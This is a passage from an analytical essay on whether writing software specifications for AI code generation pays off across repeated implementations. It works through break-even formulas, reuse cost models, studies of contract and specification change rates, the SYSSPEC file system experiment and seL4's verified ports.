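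The idea is much older than coding agents. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* argued in 1982 that people could not finish specifying a program before they began to implement it. Tornhill makes a similar case against current methods in *A Blast from the Past*, arguing that implementation is part of finding out what the program should do. The programmer Kent Beck told the Feedforward Member Podcast that getting a specification right in advance works only if you learn nothing and nothing changes. These arguments are based on experience, and none includes a count of revisions.

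### Whether revisions become rarer

Defenders of specifications mostly accept all this. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes software specifications as always incomplete and often self-contradictory. But he argues in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* that nobody has to complete one before coding starts. He says people should revise the specification as they learn what users want, and AI systems should update the code to match. He also lists implementing the same thing in several languages as an advantage of this approach.

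Brooker offers no measurements, and the argument supports writing specifications more than it supports amortization. Amortization depends on long periods in which the code changes but the specification doesn't, and people who keep improving the specification shorten those periods. Brooker doesn't claim that revisions become less frequent, so that claim would need a separate argument.

In *Specifying and Prototyping* (1984), Berry and Wing noted that two quite different methods produced good software. Some teams wrote a formal specification and checked it by machine before writing the program, while others wrote a trial version, tested it and then wrote the program again. Berry and Wing suspected that both methods worked because the finished program was a second pass through the problem, after a first pass had exposed many of its "tricky corners". If so, the first implementation should force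 more revisions to the specification than the second. Berry and Wing called their conclusions conjectures at best, looked only at successful projects and did not address a fifth or tenth implementation.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the kind of gap that remains. Suppose the tariff specification has N gaps, each new implementation independently exposes any remaining gap with probability p, and the carrier fixes every gap it finds. The expected number of new gaps that implementation k exposes is

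N × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If a specification has 100 gaps and each implementation has a one-in-two chance of exposing each remaining gap, the first implementation exposes 50, the second 25 and the fifth about three. If the chance is one in ten, the first exposes 10, the tenth still exposes about four, and 35 gaps remain after the tenth. Revisions become rarer in both cases, but obscure gaps keep turning up for a long time.

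The calculation assumes that the implementations are independent, which is optimistic when AI systems write the code. If the carrier uses the same model each time, that model may always round the fuel surcharge parcel by parcel. All ten implementations will then agree, and nobody will notice that the specification lacks a rounding rule. Using a different model or programming language gives the carrier a better chance of finding the gap, which is how the Symphony team used its five extra versions. The calculation also leaves out changes unrelated to gaps, such as the end of the December surcharge.

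Fowler expects AI agents to take over much of the clerical work of keeping specifications and code consistent, such as proposing rules they find in existing code and pointing out disagreements. People would still have to decide which of those rules they want. As of August 2026, Fowler had not seen a substantial production system whose owners could delete any part of the code and reliably regenerate it from what they had recorded elsewhere.

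## How many implementations repay a specification

A specification that people keep revising can still save work if the revisions are cheap enough. Suppose the parcel carrier can either write and audit its tariff specification and have a machine check every implementation against it, or do without and have people review each implementation in full. Five quantities determine which costs less:

- S is the cost of writing and auditing the specification.
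- R is the cost of producing and reviewing one implementation without it.
- c is the cost of generating and checking one implementation against it. This includes human review of uncovered code, meaning code whose behavior the specification doesn't determine.
- p is the specification change rate, the share of new implementations that also force a change to the specification.
- u is the average cost of making one such change and auditing the result.

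Without the specification, n implementations cost n × R. With it, they cost S + n × (c + p × u). The two are equal when

n = S / (R − c − p × u)

The denominator is what the specification saves on each implementation. If R is no larger than c + p × u, the specification saves nothing, and the carrier cannot recover S however many implementations it makes. If the specification is as long as the code, S is large and u probably is too, but the carrier can still recover S.

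The following table uses invented numbers, in working days, with S at 100 days and R at 40.

| Case | c | p | u | Days saved per implementation | Implementations needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Few revisions | 5 | 0.1 | 20 | 33 | 4 |
| Frequent revisions | 5 | 0.9 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| Frequent and expensive revisions | 5 | 0.9 | 40 | −1 | Never |
| Few revisions, much uncovered code | 30 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 13 |

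Nine times as many revisions raise the break-even count only from four to six. Even if every implementation forced a revision, the carrier would break even at the seventh, because the specification saves 35 days per implementation and a revision takes 20. To argue against a specification, one must therefore show that revisions take a long time, as well as that the specification changes whenever the code does. If a revision takes 40 days, the specification never breaks even once p reaches 0.875, and at 0.9 the carrier is 110 days worse off after ten implementations.

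Chlipala allows for "small evolutions" of the specification between one implementer and the next. A change is small if people must reread only a little of the specification. Raising the December surcharge by one euro affects one rule, but changing the order in which surcharges apply could affect hundreds. If every revision required a complete new 100-day audit, p would have to stay below 0.35.

It also helps if most revisions come early, as they would if the first implementations exposed most of the gaps. Suppose p is 0.9 for the first two implementations and 0.1 after that. The carrier saves 17 days on each of the first two and 33 on each of the next two, for a total of exactly 100, so it still breaks even at the fourth.

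### Rewrites and patches

R depends on what the carrier would otherwise have done. In a full rewrite, all 4,000 lines are new to the reviewer. For a small patch, a programmer edits a few lines, and a reviewer who already trusts the rest needs to read little else, so the specification can't save 40 days of review on a change that would have taken one day.

Suppose that for a typical patch R is 1 day, c is 0.2, p is 0.1 and u is 2. The specification then saves 0.6 days per patch, so the carrier needs 167 patches to recover its 100 days. If p rises to 0.4, the saving per patch falls to zero and the carrier never recovers them.

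The time it takes to reach these counts depends on how often a carrier changes its software. A carrier that makes one patch a week reaches the 167th in a little over three years, and one that rewrites its calculator once a year reaches the fourth rewrite at about the same time. Most companies would do some of both, and the savings from each are added together. A carrier that has done two rewrites has recovered 66 days and needs 57 patches to recover the rest.

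Comparing each new implementation with a full rewrite overstates the case for regeneration when nobody would have ordered that rewrite. If the carrier wants a faster way to look up postal codes, regenerating the whole calculator from the specification would take 5 days of work. Without the specification, a programmer would have added the new lookup to the old code in 1 day, so regeneration would take 4 days longer even if the specification never changes.

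This loss would disappear if regeneration became as cheap as Chlipala expects, but cheaper generation doesn't reduce the human part of c. A patch leaves most of the uncovered code unchanged, whereas regeneration can replace all of it, and then somebody has to review it again. The carrier could avoid this by keeping the specification, patching the code, and having a machine check that each patched version still conforms. That would preserve the value of the audit, but each patch would save only a little.

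### What older models of software reuse found

Researchers asked a very similar question about reusable code long before AI systems could write any. Frakes and Terry, in *Software Reuse*, a 1996 survey, describe a model that Gaffney and Durek published in 1989. It sets the cost of writing a piece of code for a single product at 1. Writing it so that other products can use it costs E, and fitting it into each product costs b. If n products use it, and reused code makes up a share r of a product, the product's relative cost is

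C = (b + E/n − 1) × r + 1

Reuse saves money when C is below 1, which requires b + E/n to be below 1. The break-even count is therefore E / (1 − b), whatever the share of reused code. This is the carrier's formula for a specification that never changes, with each cost divided by R, so E corresponds to S/R and b to c/R.

Gaffney and Durek estimated b at 0.85 if developers reuse only the code, because they still have to work through the requirements, design and testing. If they reuse the requirements and design too, only testing remains, and b falls to 0.08. *A Cost Benefit Model for Systematic Software Reuse* (Rothenberger and Nazareth, 2002) collected published estimates of the extra cost of writing reusable code, which ranged from nothing to 120 percent. It adopted the median of 50 percent, which puts E at 1.5. At that value, a component recovers its cost after ten uses if developers reuse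 only the code, and after two if they reuse the requirements and design too.

Regeneration doesn't match either estimate, because it reuses the requirements but discards the code, which Gaffney and Durek's cheaper case kept. To get b close to 0.08, a company would need AI systems to write new code, and machines to check it, at very little cost.

Most of the counts reported at the time were low. According to Frakes and Terry, Favaro estimated in 1991 that simple components such as stacks and lists paid off after two uses, a component for graphs after about five, and the most complex component in the project after thirteen. Managers at Toshiba thought three uses would be enough.

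But these counts are weak evidence. Frakes and Terry found that nobody had used data to derive or validate any of the cost models. Favaro's team had trouble even estimating b, because it wasn't clear whether to include the time developers spend learning to use a component. The carrier would have a similar problem with c, because an engineer may have to spend a day finding out which code the specification covers before reviewing the code it doesn't, and it isn't clear whether to include that day.

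Later models dealt with product lines, which are families of similar products built from shared parts. One in the *Software Measurement Guidebook* (Cruickshank, Felber and colleagues, including Gaffney, 1994) divides the initial investment by the number of systems a company expects to build. If the carrier expects ten implementations, it allots 10 days of specification work to each. If it then stops after two, each accounts for 50 days, and the carrier has lost 34 days overall.

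The models also differ in whether they count the cost of changing the shared parts later. An equation in *Inferring Information from Feature Diagrams to Product Line Economic Models* (2009) adds the costs of adopting the method, building the shared parts, and, for each product, reusing those parts and writing unique code. It has no term like p × u for later changes. The Software Productivity Consortium's *Reuse Adoption Guidebook* (1993) lists maintaining and enhancing the shared parts as a cost. It also warns that estimates are unreliable without historical data, and recommends varying the inputs to see whether the decision changes.

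*AI4PLE* (2026) repeats the usual expectation that a product line pays off after more than one product, and some data now support it. For *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, Krüger and Berger (2020) conducted 26 interviews at the network camera maker Axis and reviewed 57 publications. In the studies that gave figures, developing a feature for a shared platform cost a median of 20 percent more than developing it for one product. Building a new product from the platform then cost 67 percent less.

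With these medians, E is 1.2 and b is 0.33 in Gaffney and Durek's formula, so the platform breaks even at the second product. But a company that already has a product would rarely start the next one from nothing. It could copy and adapt the old code, which one study found to be 35 percent cheaper than new development. Compared with copying, the platform saves only 0.32 per product and needs four products to break even. This calculation is rough because the medians come from different studies, and some of those studies already compared platforms with copying. Still, the cheaper alternative doubles the break-even count, and patches make a specification harder to repay for the same reason.

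Krüger and Berger also found something that resembles a high u. People at Axis rated passing a bug fix on to every product as more expensive with a shared platform than with separate copies, though researchers usually assume the opposite. One of them explained that teams with long-lived separate copies don't pass fixes on. The carrier can't save money by skipping updates if its website and its drivers' scanners have to charge the same price. Whenever the tariff changes, it has to update every port still in use, with or without a specification. A rewrite replaces the old calculator, so there is still only one to update.

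Low break-even counts didn't make reuse common. A survey also called *Software Reuse* (1992) observed that reuse was still not standard practice 23 years after its early promotion, even though people widely accepted the advantage of amortizing development work. Rothenberger and Nazareth add that many companies imitated the successful reuse programs but didn't get the returns they expected. I therefore wouldn't take a calculated break-even count of four as a prediction that the carrier will see a net gain.

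### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The formula holds R fixed, but AI systems also reduce the work of producing code without a specification. Rothenberger and Nazareth found that reuse isn't worth its overhead where development is already cheap, and the same applies here. If R falls from 40 days to 10 while the other values in the few-revisions case stay the same, the specification saves only 3 days per implementation and takes 34 implementations to recover the work of writing it, and if R falls to 7 days, it never recovers that work. The answer therefore depends on careful human review remaining expensive. If the carrier is willing to accept code that nobody has read, or if AI reviewers become good enough to replace people, R falls and much of the saving disappears.

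S could fall as well. Suppose 30 of its 100 days go to writing and 70 to auditing. An AI system that halves the writing time reduces S to 85, and the carrier breaks even at the third implementation instead of the fourth. Drafting the specification even faster can't help much more, because somebody still has to audit it.

The formula also leaves out the value of fewer defects. If a reviewed calculator causes 17 more days of refunds and repairs than a proved one, the saving per implementation rises from 33 days to 50, and two implementations are enough. In the studies that Krüger and Berger reviewed, shared platforms had a median of 70 percent fewer bugs. But those companies kept the code, so a bug fixed for one product could stay fixed for the next. When code is regenerated, a bug may return unless the specification rules it out.

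Easier regeneration would probably also lead to implementations that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose the carrier would order two implementations if each took 40 days, but orders ten once each takes 7. The specification saves 33 days on each of the first two, but its gain on the other eight is smaller, because the carrier didn't think they were worth 40 days. If each of those eight is worth 15 days to the carrier, it gains 8 days on each, and the total gain is 130 days, which still covers S. If each is worth only 10 days, the total is 90, which doesn't cover S. A large number of regenerated programs therefore doesn't by itself show that their specification was a good investment.

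The timing of the implementations also matters, because the carrier pays for the specification now and gets most of the savings later. The *Reuse Adoption Guidebook* counts financing among the costs of a reuse program. If financing costs 10 percent a year and the carrier makes one implementation immediately and another every two years, it still breaks even at the fourth implementation. If it makes another only every five years, the savings from the first and all later implementations have a present value of about 87 days, and the specification never pays for itself.

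### What the evidence has to show

We can solve the formula for the number of days each implementation must save, to see which measurements would matter. If the carrier expects ten implementations, each must save at least 10 days to recover the 100 days spent on the specification.

The time spent revising a specification depends on both how often revisions occur (p) and how many days each one takes (u). With R at 40 and c at 5, p × u can be at most 25 days. A carrier whose revisions take 20 days each can tolerate a revision with every implementation, but if they take 40 days, p can be at most 0.625. Evidence about how often specifications change is most useful when it also shows how large the changes are.

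The relevant evidence for n is how often people rewrite or port a program whose behavior they want to keep. Version numbers and counts of code changes would overstate n, since most of a program's history may consist of patches, and a specification saves far less review on a patch than on a rewrite.

The remaining work in c is harder to estimate. In the few-revisions case, c can rise from 5 days to 28 before ten implementations no longer save enough time to make up for the work of specification. A carrier could use up that margin by reviewing uncovered code, testing each port by hand on real scanners, or helping an AI system when its proofs fail. If a proof covers only the pricing rules, the carrier still has to do all the work on network connections and stored data.

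The calculation should also include errors in the specification. With ten implementations and few revisions, the carrier saves a net 230 days. But a wrong rule in the specification can end up in all ten implementations, whereas separate reviews would also miss errors, but not necessarily the same one each time. If correcting the rule takes 23 days per implementation, in code changes and refunds to customers, one such error cancels the saving.

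## How often a change to the code is also a change to the specification

The specification change rate in the break-even formula has to be measured from real projects. When programmers write small specifications next to their code, the revision history records how often those specifications change. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) studied more than 7,700 revisions from 21 open-source projects written in Eiffel, C# and Java.

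The small specifications are called contracts, and the computer can check them while the program runs. A precondition states what must be true when a routine (a named piece of code) starts, and a postcondition what must be true when it finishes. For a routine that prices parcels, a precondition might be that the weight is above zero, and a postcondition that the price is not negative. A class invariant states what must stay true of some stored data between calls.

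For each revision of a project, Estler and colleagues recorded whether any routine's code changed together with its precondition or postcondition and, separately, whether any routine's code changed while both stayed the same. They then counted the revisions that met each condition over the project's history. The second count was larger in all 21 projects. If either count were equally likely to be larger in each project, the chance of the same one being larger in all 21 would be 2 × (1/2)²¹, or about one in a million.

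Contracts changed less often than code, but the published result doesn't include a rate. It is consistent with both 5 percent and 45 percent, and the difference matters for small changes. With the parcel carrier's earlier figures for patches, the specification breaks even after 143 patches at 5 percent and never does at 45 percent.

The count also makes contracts look more stable than they were, because many routines had no contract and a change to one of those counted as a change that left the specification unchanged. When Estler and colleagues excluded such routines, the overall result held but was weaker, and their test statistic implies that at least two projects showed the opposite.

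The count also excluded class invariants. In an example from the paper, a programmer adds an invariant that a list of measurements must never be empty, and the routine that copies measurements gets an extra check so that it respects the invariant. The routine's own precondition and postcondition stay the same, so the count would record a code change with no specification change, even though the new invariant prompted the code change.

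The projects were also unusual. Estler and colleagues wanted to study people who take contracts seriously, so they included only projects with at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5 percent of their elements. Of 44 Java projects that officially used a contract notation, six qualified. Several of the 21 projects are tools for verifying programs. Ten student projects showed several of the same trends, which suggests that the results don't depend entirely on experts.

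### Why partial contracts are steady

Most of the contracts were very simple. Depending on the project, 80 to 96 percent of preconditions in C# included a check that a value exists, and the figures for Java were similar. Statements about every item in a collection, which a sorting specification needs, hardly ever appeared in preconditions or postconditions.

Changing any of the carrier's 400 tariff rules would mean changing a complete tariff specification, but not a contract that requires only that a parcel record exists. The stability that Estler and colleagues found is therefore partly due to how little the contracts cover, and a complete specification would probably change more often.

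Estler and colleagues describe most of the contracts as correct but incomplete. If a contract contradicts the code, the program reports an error when it runs, so programmers can't leave the contract wrong for long. But no error appears when new code does something that no contract covers.

*Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026) examines the histories of programs verified with Gobra, a tool for proving properties of Go code. It scores the quality of each program's specifications after every commit (a recorded set of changes). In some projects, developers had to write new specifications just to keep the score level as the code grew. The score typically fell when they added code without new specifications.

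### Specifications that nobody updates

Specifications in English can go out of date without causing an error, and counting edits then makes them look stable. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who write specifications for AI coding agents and collected 470,795 specification files from public repositories. They give the example of a specification that requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes. If the team later changes the limit to 60 minutes only in the code, the specification is wrong, but its history shows no revision.

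Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of the specification files in a sample of 266 popular repositories had only one recorded commit. This doesn't show how many specifications never needed to change, because the tool that dominates the sample creates a new file for each change to a program, and the data omit a file's earlier history if someone moved it to another folder.

In a wider set of repositories, 81.2 percent of the proposed changes that touched a specification also touched code. This figure covers only changes that touched a specification, so it doesn't measure how often a code change also changes the specification. Measuring that would require data on all code changes, including the many small fixes for which interviewees said they skip the specification.

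### Twenty years of changes to a file system

In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified all 3,157 commits (code changes) to Ext4, a widely used Linux file system, from its introduction until 2025. A file system is the part of an operating system that keeps track of where each file is on the disk.

Bug fixes and maintenance made up 82.4 percent of the commits. New features made up 5.1 percent of the commits but 18.4 percent of the changed lines. The remaining commits improved performance or reliability. About 80 percent of bug fixes changed fewer than 20 lines, and about 60 percent of feature commits changed fewer than 100.

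Liu and colleagues sorted the commits by purpose and did not compare them with a specification, so it is only an inference that at least 82.4 percent of them would have left a specification of Ext4 unchanged. The inference is safe for maintenance, which they define as tidying code or improving documentation without changing behavior, but less safe for bug fixes. If the parcel calculator's heavy-parcel surcharge starts one gram too late, only the code has to change, but to fix the inconsistent rounding of the fuel surcharge, the carrier has to add a rule to the specification.

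Liu and colleagues describe two bugs that show the difference, both from fast commit, a feature that speeds up saving files by writing smaller records to the file system's log. In one, the code exited early without cleaning up and lost some updates, which any reasonable specification would forbid. In the other, new settings used the same bits as existing ones, and the developers had to redefine them. A specification of the internal layout would have to change too, but one that covers only what users see wouldn't mention those bits.

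The estimate is sensitive to how many bug fixes and maintenance commits also change the specification. If only the roughly 160 feature commits changed it, the rate would be about 5 percent. If one in ten of the bug fixes and maintenance commits did too, that would add about 260 commits and raise the rate to 13 percent.

If few of these commits changed the specification, that would also be weaker support for amortization than it seems. Most of them are patches, and a specification saves little review on a patch. A proof that the code conforms to a specification would have prevented many of the bugs, so some commits that seem to leave the specification unchanged would never have been made. Fast commit, for example, took 10 feature commits and then 55 bug fixes, more than 65 percent of which corrected mistakes in the program's logic.

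### Adding features by patching the specification

Liu and colleagues then built a file system whose developers edit only the specification. In their framework, SYSSPEC, AI models write the C code from the specification. To add a feature, a developer writes a patch to the specification, and the models regenerate the parts of the program it affects.

A SYSSPEC specification describes each module, or part of the program, in three ways:

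- Its functionality, through preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Harder modules also get a description of the algorithm.
- Its connections, meaning what the module relies on from other modules and what it guarantees to them.
- Its locks, which stop two operations from changing the same data at once.

The specification is in structured English with some mathematics. For example, it gives a file's size after a write as max(old size, offset + length), where the offset is the write's starting position. One model writes the code for a module, and another compares it with the specification and sends back corrections. A test suite then checks the whole file system. There is no machine-checked proof, so conformance is shown only for the tested inputs.

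The models generated SpecFS, a file system with 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C. It passed 690 of 754 tests, and Liu and colleagues attribute the 64 failures to unimplemented functions. They also compared each module by hand with a correct version. Two of the four models they tried got all 45 modules right. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 81.8 percent right when it had ordinary descriptions and the correct code of the surrounding modules instead of the specification.

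Liu and colleagues next added ten features modeled on Ext4's, including encryption and more precise timestamps. The patches covered 64 modules, and the models again did better with the specification than without it.

One of the ten features was extents, which record a run of neighboring blocks in a file as one entry instead of keeping a separate entry for each block. The patch first defines the new data structures, then changes the basic reading and writing operations to use them, and finally changes the module that manages the records of individual files. This last module provides the same guarantees as before, so the rest of the file system can use the new version without handling extents itself.

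Another feature was delayed allocation, which collects writes in memory and sends them to the disk in batches. It eliminated up to 99.9 percent of disk writes in some tests. Liu and colleagues list it among the changes that affect how existing operations work without altering "the intended outcome".

They also timed two tasks with the help of four graduate students. Adding extents took 4.5 hours by hand and 1.5 hours with a specification patch. Writing the module that renames files, which needs complicated locking, took 13 hours by hand and 2.4 hours from a specification. Two tasks are very little evidence, and the times don't include specifying the rest of the file system. But adding extents required a change to the specification, and the developers still saved time because that change was quick.

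SpecFS is much simpler than Ext4. It runs as an ordinary program outside the core of the operating system, does not control a disk directly, and has no protection against crashes. The experiment also can't show how often a specification changes in normal work. Liu and colleagues chose ten features and added each one by patching the specification, so by design every change to the code was also a change to the specification.

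### The level of detail sets the change rate

The switch to extents did not change what users find in their files, but the specification still had to change because it also fixed the data structures. A behavioral specification describes only what users can observe, while a design-level specification fixes data structures, algorithms or locks. SYSSPEC specifications do both. If Liu and colleagues had written only a behavioral specification, the same code change would not have required changing it. The specification change rate therefore depends as much on what the specification covers as on the program.

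What counts as observable also depends on how much the specification covers. With delayed allocation, a power failure can wipe out a batch of writes that would otherwise already be on the disk. A behavioral specification that covered power failures might have to change to allow this. The SpecFS specification doesn't cover them, so delayed allocation looks like a pure optimization.

The same research group found this pattern again in a larger program, a complete operating system that AI agents generated from about 8,000 lines of specification (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *OSFoundry*, 2026). The system passed all 70 functional tests. The group then made three optimizations, including one that gives each processor its own supply of memory. These made the system up to 4.41 times faster without changing the behavior it guarantees to other programs, but each one required a patch to the specification.

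People put design decisions in specifications, even though these details make the specification change more often, because the code often comes out worse without them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model given only a definition of sorting could just as easily write a slow method as a fast one. They also tested DeepSeek V3.1 with parts of the SYSSPEC file system specification removed. Given only the description of functionality, the model correctly wrote 12 of the 40 modules without locking and none of the five with locking. When the connections between modules were added, it got all 40 right. Adding the locking rules let it get four of the other five right, and the fifth was correct after further automatic checking.

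This trade-off may be easing. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance. Agarwal and colleagues expect people to write less design detail as models improve, at least where they added it because an agent performed badly. Using an AI model to judge 1,000 documents, they estimated that 77.6 percent of specifications currently contain implementation detail. Three-quarters of those named things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Because a programmer can rename a function without changing what the program does, they infer from the contents that specifications with more of this detail go out of date sooner, but they did not measure this.

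They advise separating the parts of a specification by how long they are likely to last. The parcel carrier could put its tariff rules in one document, which people would audit, and its choice of data structures in another. If a machine could prove that every new design still satisfied the tariff rules, the data structures document could change daily without anyone having to read it. SYSSPEC patches already end in a module whose guarantees stay the same, which serves a similar purpose, but the evidence that the new module keeps those guarantees comes from AI review and tests rather than a proof.

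### Bugs in the specification

Liu and colleagues mention that they diagnosed most of the problems in SpecFS at the level of the specification. They first found the faulty C code, then checked the design against the specification. They give no numbers, but the remark is a reason to doubt that bug fixes leave specifications unchanged.

People write Ext4's code by hand, and many of its bugs are slips that a specification would have ruled out. When a generator reliably follows its specification, most of those slips disappear, and the remaining bugs are mainly mistakes or gaps in the specification, which has to be revised to fix them. Better code generation should therefore reduce the number of bug fixes but raise the share that change the specification. That share would rise further if implementers fed their decisions back into the specification, as Breunig wants.

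The share of bug fixes that change the specification can rise even if the number of specification revisions doesn't. Suppose handwritten code has 100 bugs, of which 90 are coding mistakes and 10 are gaps in the specification. Then 10 percent of the fixes change the specification. If a generator avoids 85 of the coding mistakes, 15 bugs remain, and the same 10 revisions now make up 67 percent of the fixes. A high percentage can therefore be a sign that the code is good, and the number of revisions is a better measure of the work involved.

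### Requirements that settle

A specification could also change often at first and rarely later. In *Requirements change until they don't* (Computer Things, 2025), Hillel Wayne accepts that a formal specification may not be worth the effort while requirements keep changing, because a rough program that solves the customer's problem is far better than a solid one that doesn't. But once customers are happy with a program, they expect it to keep solving their problem when they change operating systems or have ten times as many users. Each requirement that a program meets creates another, "keep this working", which is more or less permanent.

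Wayne's example is a program that carries out each update immediately. As the number of users grows, this becomes too slow, so the developers put updates in a queue. A separate process carries out the most urgent updates first and, among equally urgent ones, the oldest first.

Customers may have relied on three properties of the old program. First, every update took effect, but in the new program an update could wait forever if more urgent ones kept arriving. Second, updates took effect in the order people made them, but now two updates could take effect in the wrong order if they went to servers whose clocks disagreed. Third, anyone who looked immediately after an update saw the new value, which is clearly not guaranteed when updates wait in a queue.

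The developers can design the queue to preserve the first two properties, and a formal specification lets them check this automatically before release. They have to drop the third, although customers may accept a weaker promise in its place. The optimization therefore also changes the behavioral specification. Wayne is writing about the design of a system, not proofs of its code, but a regenerated program could break the same promises.

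Wayne gives no counts, and the evidence that specifications settle over time is mixed. In many of the contract projects, the share of routines with contracts varied a lot early on and then leveled off, except during major redesigns. In Boogie, a program verifier, the unsettled period coincided with a port from another programming language, which is when the amortization reply depends on the specification staying stable. But these figures measure how much of the code had contracts, so the wording of a contract could change without affecting them.

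The number of commits to Ext4 fell as the file system matured, rose from Linux 4.19 onward, and peaked in version 5.10, more than a decade after Ext4 appeared. That version also introduced the fast commit feature. These counts include every kind of commit, so the requirements may have changed less than the code.

If Wayne is right, the parcel carrier should wait to write its full specification until it has finished negotiating the tariff. But waiting reduces the number of implementations that can benefit from the specification. A carrier that expects ten implementations and writes the specification after the third has seven left. In the earlier example with few revisions, it needed only four to break even.

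### A new feature under an old requirement

Farchi's banking program grew from 106 lines to 265, while its central requirement, that the total amount of money stays constant, did not change. To add scheduled transfers, Farchi specified a clock, a list of planned transfers, and the steps for adding a transfer to the list and carrying it out when it is due. This addition changed the specification if the specification includes these details, but not if it includes only the central requirement.

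The requirement still held because a planned transfer becomes an ordinary transfer when it is due. The program then subtracts an amount f from one account and adds f to another, and −f + f = 0. Putting a transfer on the list doesn't change any balance.

Farchi also proved the stronger statement that no sequence of operations can change the total, starting from any permitted point. That proof needs a separate case for each kind of operation, so adding a new kind adds a case even when the requirement stays the same.

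Farchi notes that other features, such as fees or interest, would have meant changing the requirement. If the bank charged one euro per transfer, for example, the customers' accounts would together hold one euro less after each transfer. The requirement would have to account for that euro, perhaps by including the bank's own account in the total. Farchi's example also covers only a single change to a small program.

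### Which changes touch which specification

The table sorts some typical changes, on the assumption that the behavioral and design-level specifications are separate documents. Each classification is a judgment.

| Change | Specification that has to change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a surcharge that starts at 30,001 grams instead of 30,000 | Neither | The code broke a rule that was already there |
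| Tidy the code inside one routine | Neither | Behavior and design stay the same |
| Raise the December surcharge by one euro | Behavioral | Customers pay a different price, but the design can stay the same |
| Decide how to round the fuel surcharge | Behavioral | The specification had no rule |
| Store files as extents | Design-level | Users get the same files from new data structures |
| Give each processor its own supply of memory | Design-level | Programs get the same service, faster |
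| Collect disk writes in batches | Design-level, and possibly behavioral if it covers power failures | Unsaved data may be lost when the power fails |
| Put updates in a queue | Both | Users may briefly see old values, and the design now includes a queue |
| Add scheduled transfers | Both | Users get a new operation, and the program needs a list of planned transfers |

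## Verified software that was ported and optimized under one specification

The reply depends on people not having to read each new implementation, so it is best tested on software whose developers prove that the code conforms to its specification. seL4 offers more than fifteen years of evidence. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and provides only a few services, such as running programs, passing messages between them and keeping their memory separate. Its developers completed the first proof in 2009 for a 32-bit Arm processor and have since extended it to other processors.

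### The first proof

In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, and people wrote its 200,000 lines by hand in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Testing and student projects had already found 16 bugs in the C, and verification exposed another 144.

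Estimates of the effort differ because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems gives 25 person-years for everything, including design, documentation and programming. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives about 20 for the verification. Lin's summary of the original research paper, *Paper Notes* (2026), gives about 11 for the proof work specific to seL4. Much of the rest went into research and tools that later proofs could use.

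seL4 has two formal specifications, a behavioral one, which its developers call abstract, and a design-level one. The developers proved that the C code conforms to the design-level specification, and that the abstract specification permits everything the design-level one does. If M is the code, D the design-level specification and S the abstract one, then in the notation used earlier

B(M) ⊆ P(D) ⊆ P(S)

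If the developers then prove that nothing in S lets one program overwrite another's data, the same is true of the code.

Neither specification is short compared with the code. Klein and colleagues found that, across the operations programs can request from the kernel, lines of specification grew roughly in proportion to lines of C, with a correlation of 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the design-level one. This supports the size floor, at least for operating-system code. Klein and colleagues accept that large programs will have large specifications and suggest gaining confidence in a specification by proving shorter properties about it. Such a proof can expose mistakes but, as Farchi's banking program showed, it doesn't replace an audit.

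In the break-even formula, c includes the work of proving one implementation correct. It was 5 days for the parcel carrier and years for seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that the verified kernel cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering, but less than full certification to a high security standard. Trustworthy Systems puts such certification at about $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million for seL4. A proof therefore saves money for a buyer who needs certification, but a buyer satisfied with ordinary review loses money on the first implementation and may lose more on each port.

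### The same kernel on other processors

Later proofs could build on the first one. Gernot Heiser (2020), who works on seL4 at UNSW Sydney, told the project's mailing list that 64-bit Arm would be no harder to verify than 32-bit Arm had been. The team had learned a lot from the 32-bit proof, and the proofs had become somewhat less dependent on the type of processor. The developers had also dealt with the problems of 64-bit processors on Intel's x86, and would soon do so on RISC-V, an open processor standard. The proofs differ in scope, however. When the Intel proof was announced, it didn't yet cover the security properties or the compiled machine code, both of which had been verified on Arm.

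The developers originally wrote the specifications and proofs for a single processor. According to *Architecture Split*, a guide for people who work on the proofs, when the developers came to port them, they realized that copying everything and repairing the copy would duplicate a lot of work. So they began separating the parts that hold for every processor from the parts that don't.

Brecknell's *Adapting to demand* (2020) lists threads and message passing among the shared parts. Developers mainly had to write new code for virtual memory. Each program uses its own memory addresses, and the processor looks them up in page tables to find where the data is stored. The processor's designers decide the format of these tables, so the kernel has to build them differently for each kind of processor. Almost all the processor-specific proofs were about virtual memory, and in 2020 the ports shared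 no virtual-memory proofs.

The developers make a proof shareable by turning each fact it needs about the processor into an explicit assumption. In an example from *Architecture Split*, a shared proof about creating objects in memory assumes that a memory-clearing step does nothing further. For 32-bit Arm, this takes one line to prove from the step's definition. Developers porting the kernel to RISC-V have to prove the same statement from RISC-V's definition of the step, and can then use everything that follows from it.

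The separation is still incomplete. It covers the abstract specification and the proofs of its invariants, but many of the later proofs are duplicated for each processor. A computer also has to recheck the shared proofs for each processor. Moving from 32 to 64 bits is even harder because it changes data structures in the shared part of the kernel.

The RISC-V port also changed how the developers wanted to write the specification. RISC-V's page tables are completely regular, so one short function can describe address lookup. Brecknell's team used this function in both the specification and the proofs, and planned to rewrite the Intel and Arm versions in the same way. In the break-even formula, this change counts as a revision prompted by a port, though it should make later ports take less work.

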